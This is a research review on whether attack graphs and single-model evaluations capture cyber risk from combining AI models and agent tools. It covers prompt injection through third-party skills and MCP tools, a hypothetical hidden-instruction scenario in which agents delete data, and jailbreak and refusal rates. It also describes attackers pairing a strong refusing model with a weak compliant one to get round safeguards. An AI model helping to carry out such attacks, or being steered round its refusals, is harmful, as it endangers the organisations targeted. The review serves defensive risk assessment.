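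*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) traced how malicious third-party add-ons could reach sensitive operations, and confirmed 104 vulnerabilities in 11 agents. The main tests used permissive settings, with no human approving actions. Eight of the agents offered an approval step that covered 89 of the vulnerabilities, but 31 of those could still be exploited with the step enabled. These add-ons were malicious, however, so inspecting one by itself might reveal the problem.

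*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) more directly addresses whether safe tools can be dangerous in combination. The team examined 12,230 tools that connect to AI models through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for doing so. They assumed that no tool was malicious or broken, and that the attacker could only plant text where one of the tools would read it. Under these conditions, stealing data requires the abilities to bring in outside text, read private data and send data out. From tool descriptions, the team identified 5,666 tools that might have at least one of these abilities, but practical tests confirmed only 1,062 of them.

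Of the confirmed tools, 487 could bring in text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only two could do all three. Choosing one tool for each ability gives about 37 million combinations, far too many to test or warn about individually. Checking only the tools one person has installed is much easier, and *When Safe Skills Collide* does this with skills. That check would still flag many harmless setups, because an assistant that can search the web, open files and send email has all three abilities by design.

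### Reconstructed attacks and assembled ones

Some graph tools for agents serve investigators instead. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine a list of an agent's models, tools and memories with a record of its actions, so that someone can trace a harmful action back to its source. They reproduced four complex attacks in OpenClaw and reconstructed each chain. The method could show which agent passed on a malicious instruction, but only after the attack.

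*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) graphs an attack that nobody is known to have carried out. A hidden instruction spreads through a shared add-on or memory, a later message activates it, and many agents then delete data and backups at once. Different people could supply each part, perhaps months apart. Matsuoka used the graph to find sets of defences that would block every route, and noted that scanning models or filtering messages alone would leave some routes open.

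Matsuoka also graded the evidence for each link, distinguishing laboratory demonstrations from real incidents. Researchers had shown that the individual parts could work, but as of 5 August 2026 Matsuoka had found no public record of an attack that followed the complete path. Matsuoka treated the scenario as technically credible but did not estimate its likelihood, because success rates measured in separate experiments may not hold when the steps have to work together.

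## How well attack graphs have predicted real attackers

An attack graph can be a poor guide to what attackers achieve even when every step in it is technically credible, as in Matsuoka's scenario. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) tested this directly by running the attack graph program MulVAL on a network that skilled people also attacked, then comparing the results. MulVAL did worse than random guessing. They knew of no earlier test of an attack graph program against observed attacks.

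### Two days of attacks on 199 machines

The test took place in a cyber range, a simulated computer network for trying attacks safely. It held more than a thousand virtual machines. The researchers monitored 199 of them, which belonged to eight fictitious organisations. These organisations ranged in size from a few computers to several sub-networks separated by firewalls. The machines ran ordinary office and server software, mostly in old versions, and some had not been updated for a decade. Scripts simulated the employees. They followed the recorded habits of 17 real office workers, but clicked every link and opened every attachment in their email.

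Two teams attacked the networks for 48 hours in November 2012. One consisted of security researchers from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, where Sommestad worked, and the other of specialists from the Swedish Armed Forces. They had to find secret keys hidden in the networks, using only publicly available tools and publicly known exploits. They logged 134 attempts to break in and gained full control of 40 machines.

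The researchers gave MulVAL better information than most network owners could. They took the network layout from the files used to create the network, and the access rules from the firewalls. To list the bugs, they repeatedly ran Nexpose, a commercial vulnerability scanner, under controlled conditions. MulVAL then worked out which machines an outsider could fully control. Its graphs contained 495,360 attack paths.

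| MulVAL's verdict on full control | Attackers succeeded | Attackers did not succeed | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 80 | 8% |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 119 | 29% |
| All machines | 40 | 159 | 199 | 20% |

MulVAL predicted 6 of the 40 successful attacks, or 15%. A random pick of 80 machines would have been expected to include about 16. The attackers took over 20% of all the machines, but they took the flagged machines at less than half that rate and the cleared ones at about 1.4 times that rate. If the predictions had been useful, the flagged machines would have had the higher rate. An owner who used them to decide what to repair first would have worked mostly on machines that the attackers never took.

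### Why MulVAL missed most of the attacks

The first cause was the scanner, Nexpose. Attackers compromised each of the 34 missed machines through a bug that it had not reported. An earlier study cited by Sommestad and Sandström had found that scanners detect only about half of the bugs in a network, and MulVAL has no way to account for the bugs they miss.

The researchers then added the missing bugs by hand, but MulVAL still missed 27 of the 40 successes. This time it missed them because its rules treated any bug exploitable over a network as giving the attacker only limited rights on the machine, with a further step needed for full control. The bugs that Nexpose had missed could give full control immediately. The US government's public bug database rated all but one of them as having full impact, so better information was available. The 13 correct verdicts were partly luck, because none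 of the attack paths MulVAL found for them quite matched what the attackers had done.

Correcting the rights that each bug grants could recover the remaining 27, and so could counting any access to a machine as a success instead of requiring full control.

| What MulVAL had to work with | Successes foreseen, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Scanner results only | 6 |
| Missed bugs added | 13 |
| Missed bugs added and their effects corrected | 40, or 39 according to the paper's conclusion |
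| Missed bugs added and any access counted | 40 |

When any access counted, MulVAL also flagged the vast majority of the untouched machines. With nearly every machine flagged, the share of correct warnings couldn't be much higher than the base rate of 20%. An owner would have learned almost nothing from these warnings about where the attackers would succeed.

Correcting the effects gave a near-perfect score and looks like the better repair, but the researchers did it in hindsight, adding bugs they knew the attackers had used. An owner preparing for an attack would have had to find those bugs without the attackers' logs.

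### Was the test fair?

The result is a fair test of the scanner and attack graph together, which is what an owner would use. Sommestad and Sandström concede that it partly reflects the scanner, Nexpose, and they see little reason to doubt MulVAL's reasoning when its input is correct. But perfect scans would not have fixed the problem with access rights, and researchers had promoted attack graphs as practical because scanners could supply the facts automatically. MulVAL's makers recommended a different scanner, Nessus, but a 2011 comparison gave no reason to expect it to be more accurate.

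The networks were also much more vulnerable than a typical company's. That should have helped MulVAL, since scanners and databases ought to have the best information on old, well-known bugs. The attackers chose their own targets and may have spent hours on one machine and seconds on another. Presumably they looked for exploitable bugs within reach, much as MulVAL does, so they should have concentrated on the machines it flagged. It is therefore hard to explain their low success rate on those machines by uneven effort.

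A bigger reason for caution is that the 40 successes were not independent. In 24 of them, the attackers used the same 2008 Windows bug, which Nexpose never reported. If Nexpose had found it and MulVAL had judged its effect correctly, the score might have risen from 6 to about 30. So this one omission may largely explain the most striking result, that machines called impossible to compromise were compromised more than three times as often as those called possible. A different scanner might have reversed that result. But it is a serious weakness in the method that one missing entry can make so many verdicts wrong.

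Sommestad and Sandström advise readers to treat their results with caution and to run further tests, because their own test covered one program, one scanner and two teams. They also think the findings should extend to programs that work in much the same way, such as NetSPA, and they recommend expecting less of attack graphs as a practical tool.

### Possible attacks and likely ones

The most important objection is that an attack graph shows which attacks are possible, so a possible attack that did not happen within two days should not count against MulVAL. On this view, MulVAL may have been right to flag the 74 machines that the attackers failed to compromise. The attackers may have been unlucky or short of time. Against those machines they typically guessed passwords, emailed malware or attacked web applications, and rarely tried the reliable exploits on MulVAL's paths.

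Sommestad and Sandström reply that this can't excuse the other 34 machines, which attackers took over even though they were classed as impossible to compromise. If "possible" includes attacks with only a tiny chance of success, then "impossible" must mean no chance. They add that MulVAL's designers don't seem to have built a worst-case program, which would have assumed that a bug exploitable over the network might give full control, because some do.

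This reply is convincing about the false negatives. Its objection about the false positives is also sound, but accepting it makes the graph less useful. No failed attack could then show that a path was wrongly included, and nobody can act on half a million paths without some way to rank them. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* has the same problem, as most of its paths had nothing to do with an exercise's real weaknesses. The paper argues against pruning the rules to fit the known answers because that might stop an AI agent from finding another way in. That is reasonable if a machine will try the paths, but less so if a person has to read them.

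Later experiments show that a possible attack can be very unlikely to succeed. Holm and Sommestad (2017), in *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, scanned 204 vulnerable machines in a cyber range, chose exploits that matched the results and ran each one following planned steps. Eight of their 1,223 attempts succeeded, all using the same exploit for the Windows bug behind the 24 break-ins of 2012. They concluded that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices who couldn't adapt them. For such attackers, NetSPA's assumption that anyone who can reach a bug will exploit it would have been wrong more than 99% of the time.

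An analyst could instead try to estimate the chance of success for each bug. *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation*, by Holm and Rodhe, describes a statistical model trained on exploit attempts against 1,179 machines. It reached 98.2% accuracy in cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from its training. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because always predicting failure is also highly accurate when success is rare. In the 2017 experiment, it would have been right in 99.3% of cases. Holm and Rodhe's model estimates the chance of success for single exploits, so an analyst would still have to combine its estimates along a path.

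The likelihood also depends on who is attacking. For *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson tested four programs that imitate human attackers on identical copies of one network. They ran 283 tests of about six hours each in November and December 2024. The network had 56 machines, and each program started with access to one of them. The table compares how much of the ATT&CK catalogue each program supports, at least in part, with the share of the other 55 machines it took over on average.

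| Program | ATT&CK techniques supported | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Lore | 49% | 97% |
| Caldera | 54% | 7% |
| Infection Monkey | 10% | 0% |
| Deep Exploit | 6% | 0% |

Lore is Holm and Helgeson's in-house program, and they acknowledge that the network resembled ones it had encountered before, which gave it an advantage. The network also had no antivirus software or other active defence. The size of the gap between Lore and Caldera is therefore uncertain, but Caldera's own result is still informative. Caldera supported more techniques than any other program, yet it took over other machines only when it started from an account with administrator rights on every Windows workstation. Going further required longer sequences in which one technique supplied what the next one needed. Even a long list of an attacker's techniques was therefore a poor guide to what the attacker could do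 by combining them.

None of the four programs used a published attack graph, so this did not test one. But it shows that the same network can be almost completely open to one attacker (97%) and closed to another (0%), so a graph that marks an attack as "possible" without specifying the attacker omits information that can change the result. Phillips and Swiler accounted for this in 1998 with an attacker profile. MulVAL's facts for the Swedish test described the network and its users in detail, but not the skill of the two teams.

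### Tests against experts and in simulators

Most other attempts to validate attack graphs have compared them with human judgement. Researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, developed the Cyber Security Modelling Language (CySeMoL), and later a successor, to estimate how likely attacks on a modelled system are to succeed. *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment*, a thesis written in collaboration with the successor's developers and the engineering company ABB, describes a kind of Turing test of the successor. Four security experts and the program each produced attack paths for a model of an industrial control system, and the program's paths seemed as probable to a fifth expert as the other experts' did. CySeMoL had done similarly well in an earlier study.

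These results are encouraging for anyone who would otherwise have to hire an expert, but a path that seems probable to one person may still fail. Malacaria and Zhang's experiment with language models showed that an attack can easily look realistic without being the right one. The fifth expert also worked for the company that took part in the study.

Katsikeas, Rencelj Ling and colleagues (2024) ran a more demanding test of coreLang, a later KTH language that generates attack graphs for ordinary computer systems. They tried to prove their own language wrong. According to KTH's project page, *coreLang validation*, they compared it with human experts, training data from penetration testing and random guessers. On average, coreLang's simulated attacks gave better assessments than the experts did, although some experts did better on particular questions. Both coreLang and the experts did much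 better than random guessing. Unlike the Swedish exercise with MulVAL, this test didn't involve predicting what a team of attackers would do to a network over two days.

Neither approach shows how well experts predict what intruders do. If the experts and the program rely on the same public information about known bugs, they may well miss the same attacks.

Researchers have also lacked data for testing attack graphs against real systems. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) reported that no collection of attack graphs from real systems was publicly available, so its experiments used artificial ones. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on planning attacks for cyber defence exercises, still described programs like MulVAL as generating graphs from recorded bugs without checking that an attacker could exploit them.

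In *The MAL Simulator* (September 2026), Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues presented a program for simulating attacks and defences on graphs like coreLang's. They based their simulations on a network in CRATE, a Swedish cyber range, so they could in principle have compared simulated attacks with attacks on that network. They said they did not evaluate how well the simulator predicts attacks. A fair comparison would need an attacker that behaves the same way in the simulation and on the network, which is hard to build, and they knew of little earlier work to follow.

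They did use the range to check one assumption, that false alarms are spread evenly across the network and the steps of an attack, and found it was wrong. Small errors in the alarms also made a large difference within the simulator. A simple defence strategy had an average cost of about 6,100 on the simulator's scale when alarms were perfect, but about 61,700 when each step the attacker had taken had a 1% chance of going unnoticed and each step not taken had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. Doing nothing cost about 81,000. The defence therefore lost most of its benefit at a false alarm rate below the real network's average of 1.7%.

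### The missing test on AI tools

Two searches of preprints on the accuracy of attack graphs found no study that built a graph over separately released AI models and then scored it against later misuse. Neither search focused on AI models, so such a study may exist. The closest work does not predict later misuse. Gandhi and colleagues wrote their rules around attacks they had designed themselves, and Anthropic's mapping of banned accounts started from misuse that had already happened. Some of the modelling is also at an early stage; KTH offers the design of a threat-modelling language for prompt injection and Model Context Protocol attacks as a master's thesis project.

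A graph of AI tools would be harder to score than MulVAL. The Swedish teams logged their failures as well as their successes, so the researchers could fill in all four cells of the table. Attackers who combine AI models and fail have no reason to tell anyone, and successful attacks may go unnoticed.

Without a direct test, any lesson from networks is an inference, but at least two of MulVAL's errors would probably recur with AI tools. The first is an incomplete inventory. Scanners missed about half the bugs in a network, and AI tools have no equivalent of a scanner. An analyst could list the models that companies have released, but not the copies that people have altered in private. A single omission could also cause many errors, as the Windows bug did. If the analyst overlooked an ability of a popular open-weight model, the graph could wrongly show every combination that depends on that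 ability as safe.

The second error is to assume the wrong thing about what a capability lets an attacker do. MulVAL applied one rule to every bug exploitable over a network, and the rule was wrong for the bugs that mattered most. Someone building a graph of AI tools would be similarly tempted to give every model with a similar test score the same ability. This is risky because in experiments by Jones and colleagues, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B had similar scores on their own but very different scores when used with Claude 3 Opus.

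The choice of threshold would probably cause problems too. If the analyst counts a step as possible only when a model completes it reliably, the graph will leave out attacks by people willing to retry or repair a poor answer. If the analyst counts any useful help, nearly every capable model will qualify and the graph will flag most combinations, as MulVAL flagged most machines once any access was enough.

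The low success rates in the older experiments are less likely to carry over. Exploits failed in the 2017 experiment partly because novices could not adapt them to the target, and language models can now do some of that adaptation. In the experiments by Russinovich and colleagues, some open-weight models exploited flaws in real software without consulting a stronger model. An attack that was possible but unlikely in 2017 may therefore be likely now, even if the target has not changed.

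## What tests of single models show and what they leave out

People worry about combinations partly because one tool may not be able to carry out an attack alone. That reason had weakened by December 2026, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had reported that two OpenAI models each broke into a hardened simulated company network without human help. How much this reduces the importance of combinations depends on what single-model evaluations measure and which models attackers can get.

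### Questions and short tasks

The simplest evaluations are multiple-choice questions and short exercises. Many of the exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a piece of text, the flag, hidden behind a security weakness. AISI grades its short tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. About a year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks.

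Short tasks are easy to repeat and usually easy to mark, but each one tests a skill in isolation. In attack-graph terms, it tests whether a model can take one step when every precondition is already in place. It doesn't show whether the model can create those preconditions, and a model that fails may still be dangerous if another tool can take the step for it.

Short tasks also stop being informative once models solve nearly all of them. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once.

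### Studies of how much a model helps people

An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task when they have an AI model. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the American research institute RAND ran using chatbots from August 2025. Novices and more technical users had eight hours for capture-the-flag challenges. Almost nobody solved the harder ones, even with AI, and the overall benefit of AI was not statistically significant.

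The team later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in mainly to deal with stuck processes.

A result that had looked reassuring was therefore out of date within about eight months. The retest changed both the model and the scaffold, so it doesn't show which change mattered more. It also removed most of the human's part in the work, which the original study was designed to measure.

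Sperisen and colleagues also noticed one AI model building on another model's earlier progress against the same target, which saved time and money. This was an incidental observation, not a controlled test of combinations, but it suggests that an attacker may not have to copy one model's output into a request to another, because the second model can find what the first left behind on the target.

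### Whole attacks on a cyber range

A cyber range tests whether a model can join the steps together. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish it.

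The Last Ones was weakly defended, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. For its next major test, AISI wanted a network with stronger security and no planted route. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that AISI spent five months on this range, called Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

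| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides running existing hacking tools, the models formed and tested hypotheses about the network, and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

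Three conditions of the test made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do without them, which may be more than a customer could get them to do. No defenders were there to notice the intruder and shut it out. A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. In an attack graph, this would mean that some preconditions were already met, so the result is weaker evidence about intruders who start with no access. The sample is also small. Even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%.

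The test still provides useful evidence about attack graphs. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security specialists had analysed the likely threats to the network and reviewed its design. They had not deliberately left an attack route, but the models found one during the range test. A graph built from the designers' knowledge might well have missed it too.

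However, a single strong model can't yet do everything. On Irregular's hardest suite, which uses real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones. It solved none of the "Elite" challenges.

### What is left for a second model to do

Most of the combinations that Jones and colleagues tested paired a strong model that refuses malicious requests with a weak one that complies with them. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra was both capable and compliant. If one model can complete a whole attack, a second adds little capability. The second model is then useful to an attacker mainly because the public version of the first refuses malicious requests, and because the first model's developer can monitor for abuse and close accounts.

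Brown and colleagues found that combining models helped attackers most when the strong model was hard to jailbreak. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that accounts it considers high-risk face stricter limits. Attackers may respond by sending Astra only the harmless-looking parts of a task. OpenAI has also made its safeguards better at using context from several conversations, which should help against an attacker who splits a task between sessions but not against one who splits it between different companies' models.

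The main reply to this argument is that most attackers don't use the strongest model. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September 2026. The NCSC linked the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. It also said that the weaknesses they exploited were not new and that the agents' tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. These attackers may still lack abilities that a stronger model could supply.

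AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* suggests how much a stronger model might add. The best open-weight model in the comparison, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but on ranges it was almost seven months behind. In The Last Ones it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether such models stall because they can't do a particular step or because they can't sustain a long plan. This matters for combinations because a little advice from a stronger model might solve a single hard step, as it sometimes did in the experiments by Russinovich and colleagues, but an attacker whose model can't sustain a plan would need someone or something else to run the whole attack.

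Price is another reason to combine models. AISI put the cost of a long range run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could save money by using the cheapest model and switching to another only when it got stuck. Refusals would be a small obstacle, since DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally and AISI got past those refusals by asking again.

The gap may not last long. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could match the Zero Energy results between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. A lag of a few months also means a bigger gap in ability than it used to. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net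 Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months would leave the best closed models able to handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Until open-weight models catch up, combining them with closed models could still give an attacker more ability as well as a way round refusals.

### Google DeepMind's attack stages

Researchers can't tell from a high test score which attacks will become easier, so some have tried to connect scores to the steps of real attacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) began with a catalogue, compiled by Google's threat analysts, of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware, and divided each into stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's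 final objective.

They then looked for bottlenecks, stages that demand a lot of time, money or skill from attackers. To find them, they used detailed records of past incidents and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage is relative to the others. AI should matter most when it makes a bottleneck less demanding, since speeding up an easy stage changes little.

To measure this, the team at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges, each linked to at least one bottleneck. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50, but only 1 of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 40% at avoiding detection, 30% at developing malware, 11% at reconnaissance and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at that time mainly added speed and scale. The Zero Energy results have superseded that conclusion, but the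 breakdown is still useful because a single average would have hidden that the model was most likely to fail at exploiting vulnerabilities.

The framework is meant to score each model on how much it could reduce attackers' costs, but the score doesn't cover combinations of models. If one model made reconnaissance cheap and another made exploitation cheap, each might look only moderately worrying, even though an attacker could use both.

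### SaferAI's estimates of annual losses

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went further and estimated losses in dollars. Most of the team's core members work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They modelled nine scenarios, from amateurs who send phishing emails to states that spy on other governments. In each scenario, the calculation has four factors:

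annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success comes from a simplified attack path. Murray and colleagues took the relevant tactics from the ATT&CK catalogue and assumed that the attacker must succeed at all of them. They then multiplied the probabilities:

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × P(s₃ | s₂, B) × …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on mean success at each tactic, and B is the AI's benchmark score. Each probability is conditional on success at the previous tactic and on the AI's capability. This avoids some of the error from treating related steps as independent.

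The team considered using attack trees, which are closely related to attack graphs, but rejected them for three reasons. No single network could represent a whole class of targets, data on particular network set-ups were scarce, and a full tree would have required too many expert estimates. The ATT&CK version needs at most 14 tactics, but it leaves out alternative routes through the network. It keeps OR conditions only within a tactic, where an attacker may have several techniques to try.

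The first set of inputs describes a world in which attackers get no significant help from AI. Murray and colleagues estimated these inputs from crime statistics, company reports and case studies, then asked a security expert to review each scenario. For the second set, which describes how the numbers change as AI improves, they used the CyBench and BountyBench security tasks. For example, an expert might have to judge how often ransomware attackers would get into a network if their AI could solve a particular BountyBench task.

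Nobody has data that could settle this question, so the answers are judgements. Nine security experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each made 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then revised them. Because this took so much work, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other eight scenarios and had it play five different experts. The team then used a computer to draw many random values from the estimated ranges and calculate a range of possible losses.

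In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs. Expected losses were higher still if the AI could do every benchmark task. None of the four factors consistently caused most of the increase, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause.

The two scenarios in which estimated losses fell, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, show how fragile the estimates are. Claude explained that AI tools would sometimes hinder the attackers. But it also gave narrower ranges than the ones it had received for the world without AI, leaving out some of the extreme outcomes that had raised the average. At least part of the fall is therefore probably an artefact of the narrower ranges.

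In the ransomware scenario that both groups estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than theirs, and it expected a much smaller rise in total losses. The humans also made some odd estimates. For example, one expert put a value with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

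The inputs are also out of date. The highest BountyBench score the team used was 12.5%, and two of the open-weight models that Russinovich and colleagues tested in 2026 scored much higher without help. The difficulty rankings behind such inputs may also be unreliable. The team assumed that a model that can do a hard task can also do easier ones, but on Irregular's suite, GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges (39%) than on medium ones (30%).

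### Whether the SaferAI models allow for several tools

Murray and colleagues' calculation includes a limited combination of tools, though they didn't set out to model one. Their CyBench score came from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and their BountyBench score from OpenAI's o3. In each attack, some steps depend on the CyBench score and others on the BountyBench score. The imagined attacker therefore has the better of two companies' models for each kind of step, although the paper describes this as a single AI with the best current capabilities.

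The calculation can also accept a range of scores instead of a single score, which Murray and colleagues suggest as a way to represent several models. A range would not capture an attacker who divides the work between models. Suppose an attack has two steps. Model A succeeds at the first 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, and model B's rates are the reverse. Either model alone completes the attack 9% of the time, so the average is also 9%. An attacker who gives each model the step it is good at will succeed 81% of the time.

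Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. They defend this cautious assumption by noting that people can still jailbreak the leading models. But it means their calculation can't show how much an attacker gains by using a second model to get around refusals. They suggest adding a factor for the chance of getting unrestricted access, though its value would depend on which other models the attacker could use.

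### What developers and the EU require

Developers' safety policies mostly set limits for one model at a time. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. AISI said its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold.

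A threshold of this kind suits a model that can act alone but is poorly suited to one that becomes dangerous only when combined with another tool, because the strong model in a combination may never carry out a whole attack itself. Public test results from AISI and Irregular also cover each OpenAI model separately, and neither organization reported how well those models work with another developer's.

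The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to covering combinations. The European Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists interactions with other AI models among the sources of risk that developers should consider, and includes other AI models among the tools a model might have access to. Under the code, evaluators should also match the skill of realistic attackers and use scaffolds and tools like those the model will have in practice.

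However, the code doesn't require developers to test their models together with a rival's. A developer could reasonably read the wording as referring to products that connect several models. The code leaves developers to decide whether to test for combinations of unconnected services.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from the American consultancy Booz Allen, warns that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk". It recommends testing a model together with its scaffold, tools and degree of autonomy. This is a sensible improvement, but it is still a single-model evaluation if the system contains only one model.

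### Marginal risk

Developers often argue that they should be responsible only for the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. This is called marginal risk. To estimate it, someone has to compare two worlds that are identical except for the new model:

marginal risk = risk with existing tools and the new model − risk with existing tools alone

The marginal risk of the same release can vary widely depending on which tools already exist, including other developers' models. In the code experiments by Jones and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus would have added nothing if no weak model had existed, about 39 percentage points if the attacker had only Llama 2 70B, and about 3 points if the attacker could already combine Llama with Claude 3 Sonnet.

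Another developer's release can therefore lower a model's marginal risk if the new model is a substitute, or raise it if the new model is a useful partner. This means a developer's assessment can go out of date even if its own model doesn't change. Opus became more dangerous each time someone published a weak model that could make good use of its help. A developer can respond by tightening access if its model is closed, but not if the weights are open, because people keep the copies they have downloaded.

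Assessments of marginal risk can also miss a large increase made up of small ones. If ten developers each release a model that adds 3 points to an attacker's success rate, each can truthfully say that its release made little difference, even though the total has risen by 30 points. Substitutes cause a related problem. In its February 2025 framework, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If any one of three strong models would complete a dangerous pair, none of them uniquely enables the scenario.

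One solution is to use a fixed starting point. Murray and colleagues compare every level of AI with a world in which attackers get no significant help from it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly measured a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. A fixed starting point keeps small increases from going uncounted, but it doesn't show whether holding back one more model would make anyone safer. For that decision, the right comparison is with the tools available now.

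OpenAI's 2025 framework said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Loosening them may be reasonable if attackers would use the other system instead of OpenAI's. But if attackers could do more by combining the two, the release is a reason to strengthen safeguards. Someone would have to test the models together to find out which is the case.

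Developers can't easily assess these combinations alone. They can test their model with anything already on the market, but they usually can't see what their competitors will release next month. A government institute that receives models from several companies before release knows more about what is coming. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and said in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expected to test other companies' leading models in future.

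### Evaluations and attack graphs compared

Testing combinations directly is affordable on a small scale. Twelve runs on Zero Energy at $168 each cost about $2,000. At that price per combination, testing every pair among 50 AI tools would cost about $2.5 million, and testing every group of three would cost nearly $40 million. Those totals assume only one way of dividing the work within each group. An attack graph can cover all the groups at once for very little money, but its accuracy is limited by its rules.

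| | Single-model evaluations | Attack graphs |
|---|---|---|
| What they test | What one model can do or will agree to do, with or without tools | Whether known steps can lead from a starting point to a harmful goal |
| Source of evidence | Attempts that testers observe | Facts from scanners and databases, and rules that people write; for AI tools, mostly judgement and earlier experiments |
| Coverage of combinations | None, unless testers add a second model | Every combination that the rules describe, including untried ones |
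| Typical error | Missing a danger that appears only with another tool, or overstating success because nobody defends the test network | Missing attacks that depend on an unlisted fact or step, as MulVAL missed 34 of 40 break-ins, or flagging attacks that rarely work |
| Cost of updating | New runs for each model, and a new range once models solve the old one; Zero Energy took five months to build | Usually little computing time, but people must find and check the new facts and rules |

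## What misuse reports show about attackers who use several AI tools

Evaluations and attack graphs deal with what attackers could do. The main public evidence of what they have done with AI comes from the companies that sell the tools, which investigate suspicious accounts, ban them and publish reports on some of the cases. OpenAI began publishing these reports in February 2024, and Anthropic and Google publish similar ones.

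By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says a growing number of attackers appear to use several AI models. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. Neither report gives a count, so the share of attackers who do this is unknown.

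Using several models in one operation doesn't make them dangerous together. An attacker may use them side by side, on jobs that don't depend on each other. In a handover, one model takes over work from another or builds on its output. In a joint result, the attacker gets something that none of the models would have provided alone. Spera's proof and the experiments by Jones and colleagues are about joint results, so an attack graph of AI tools would have to predict those.

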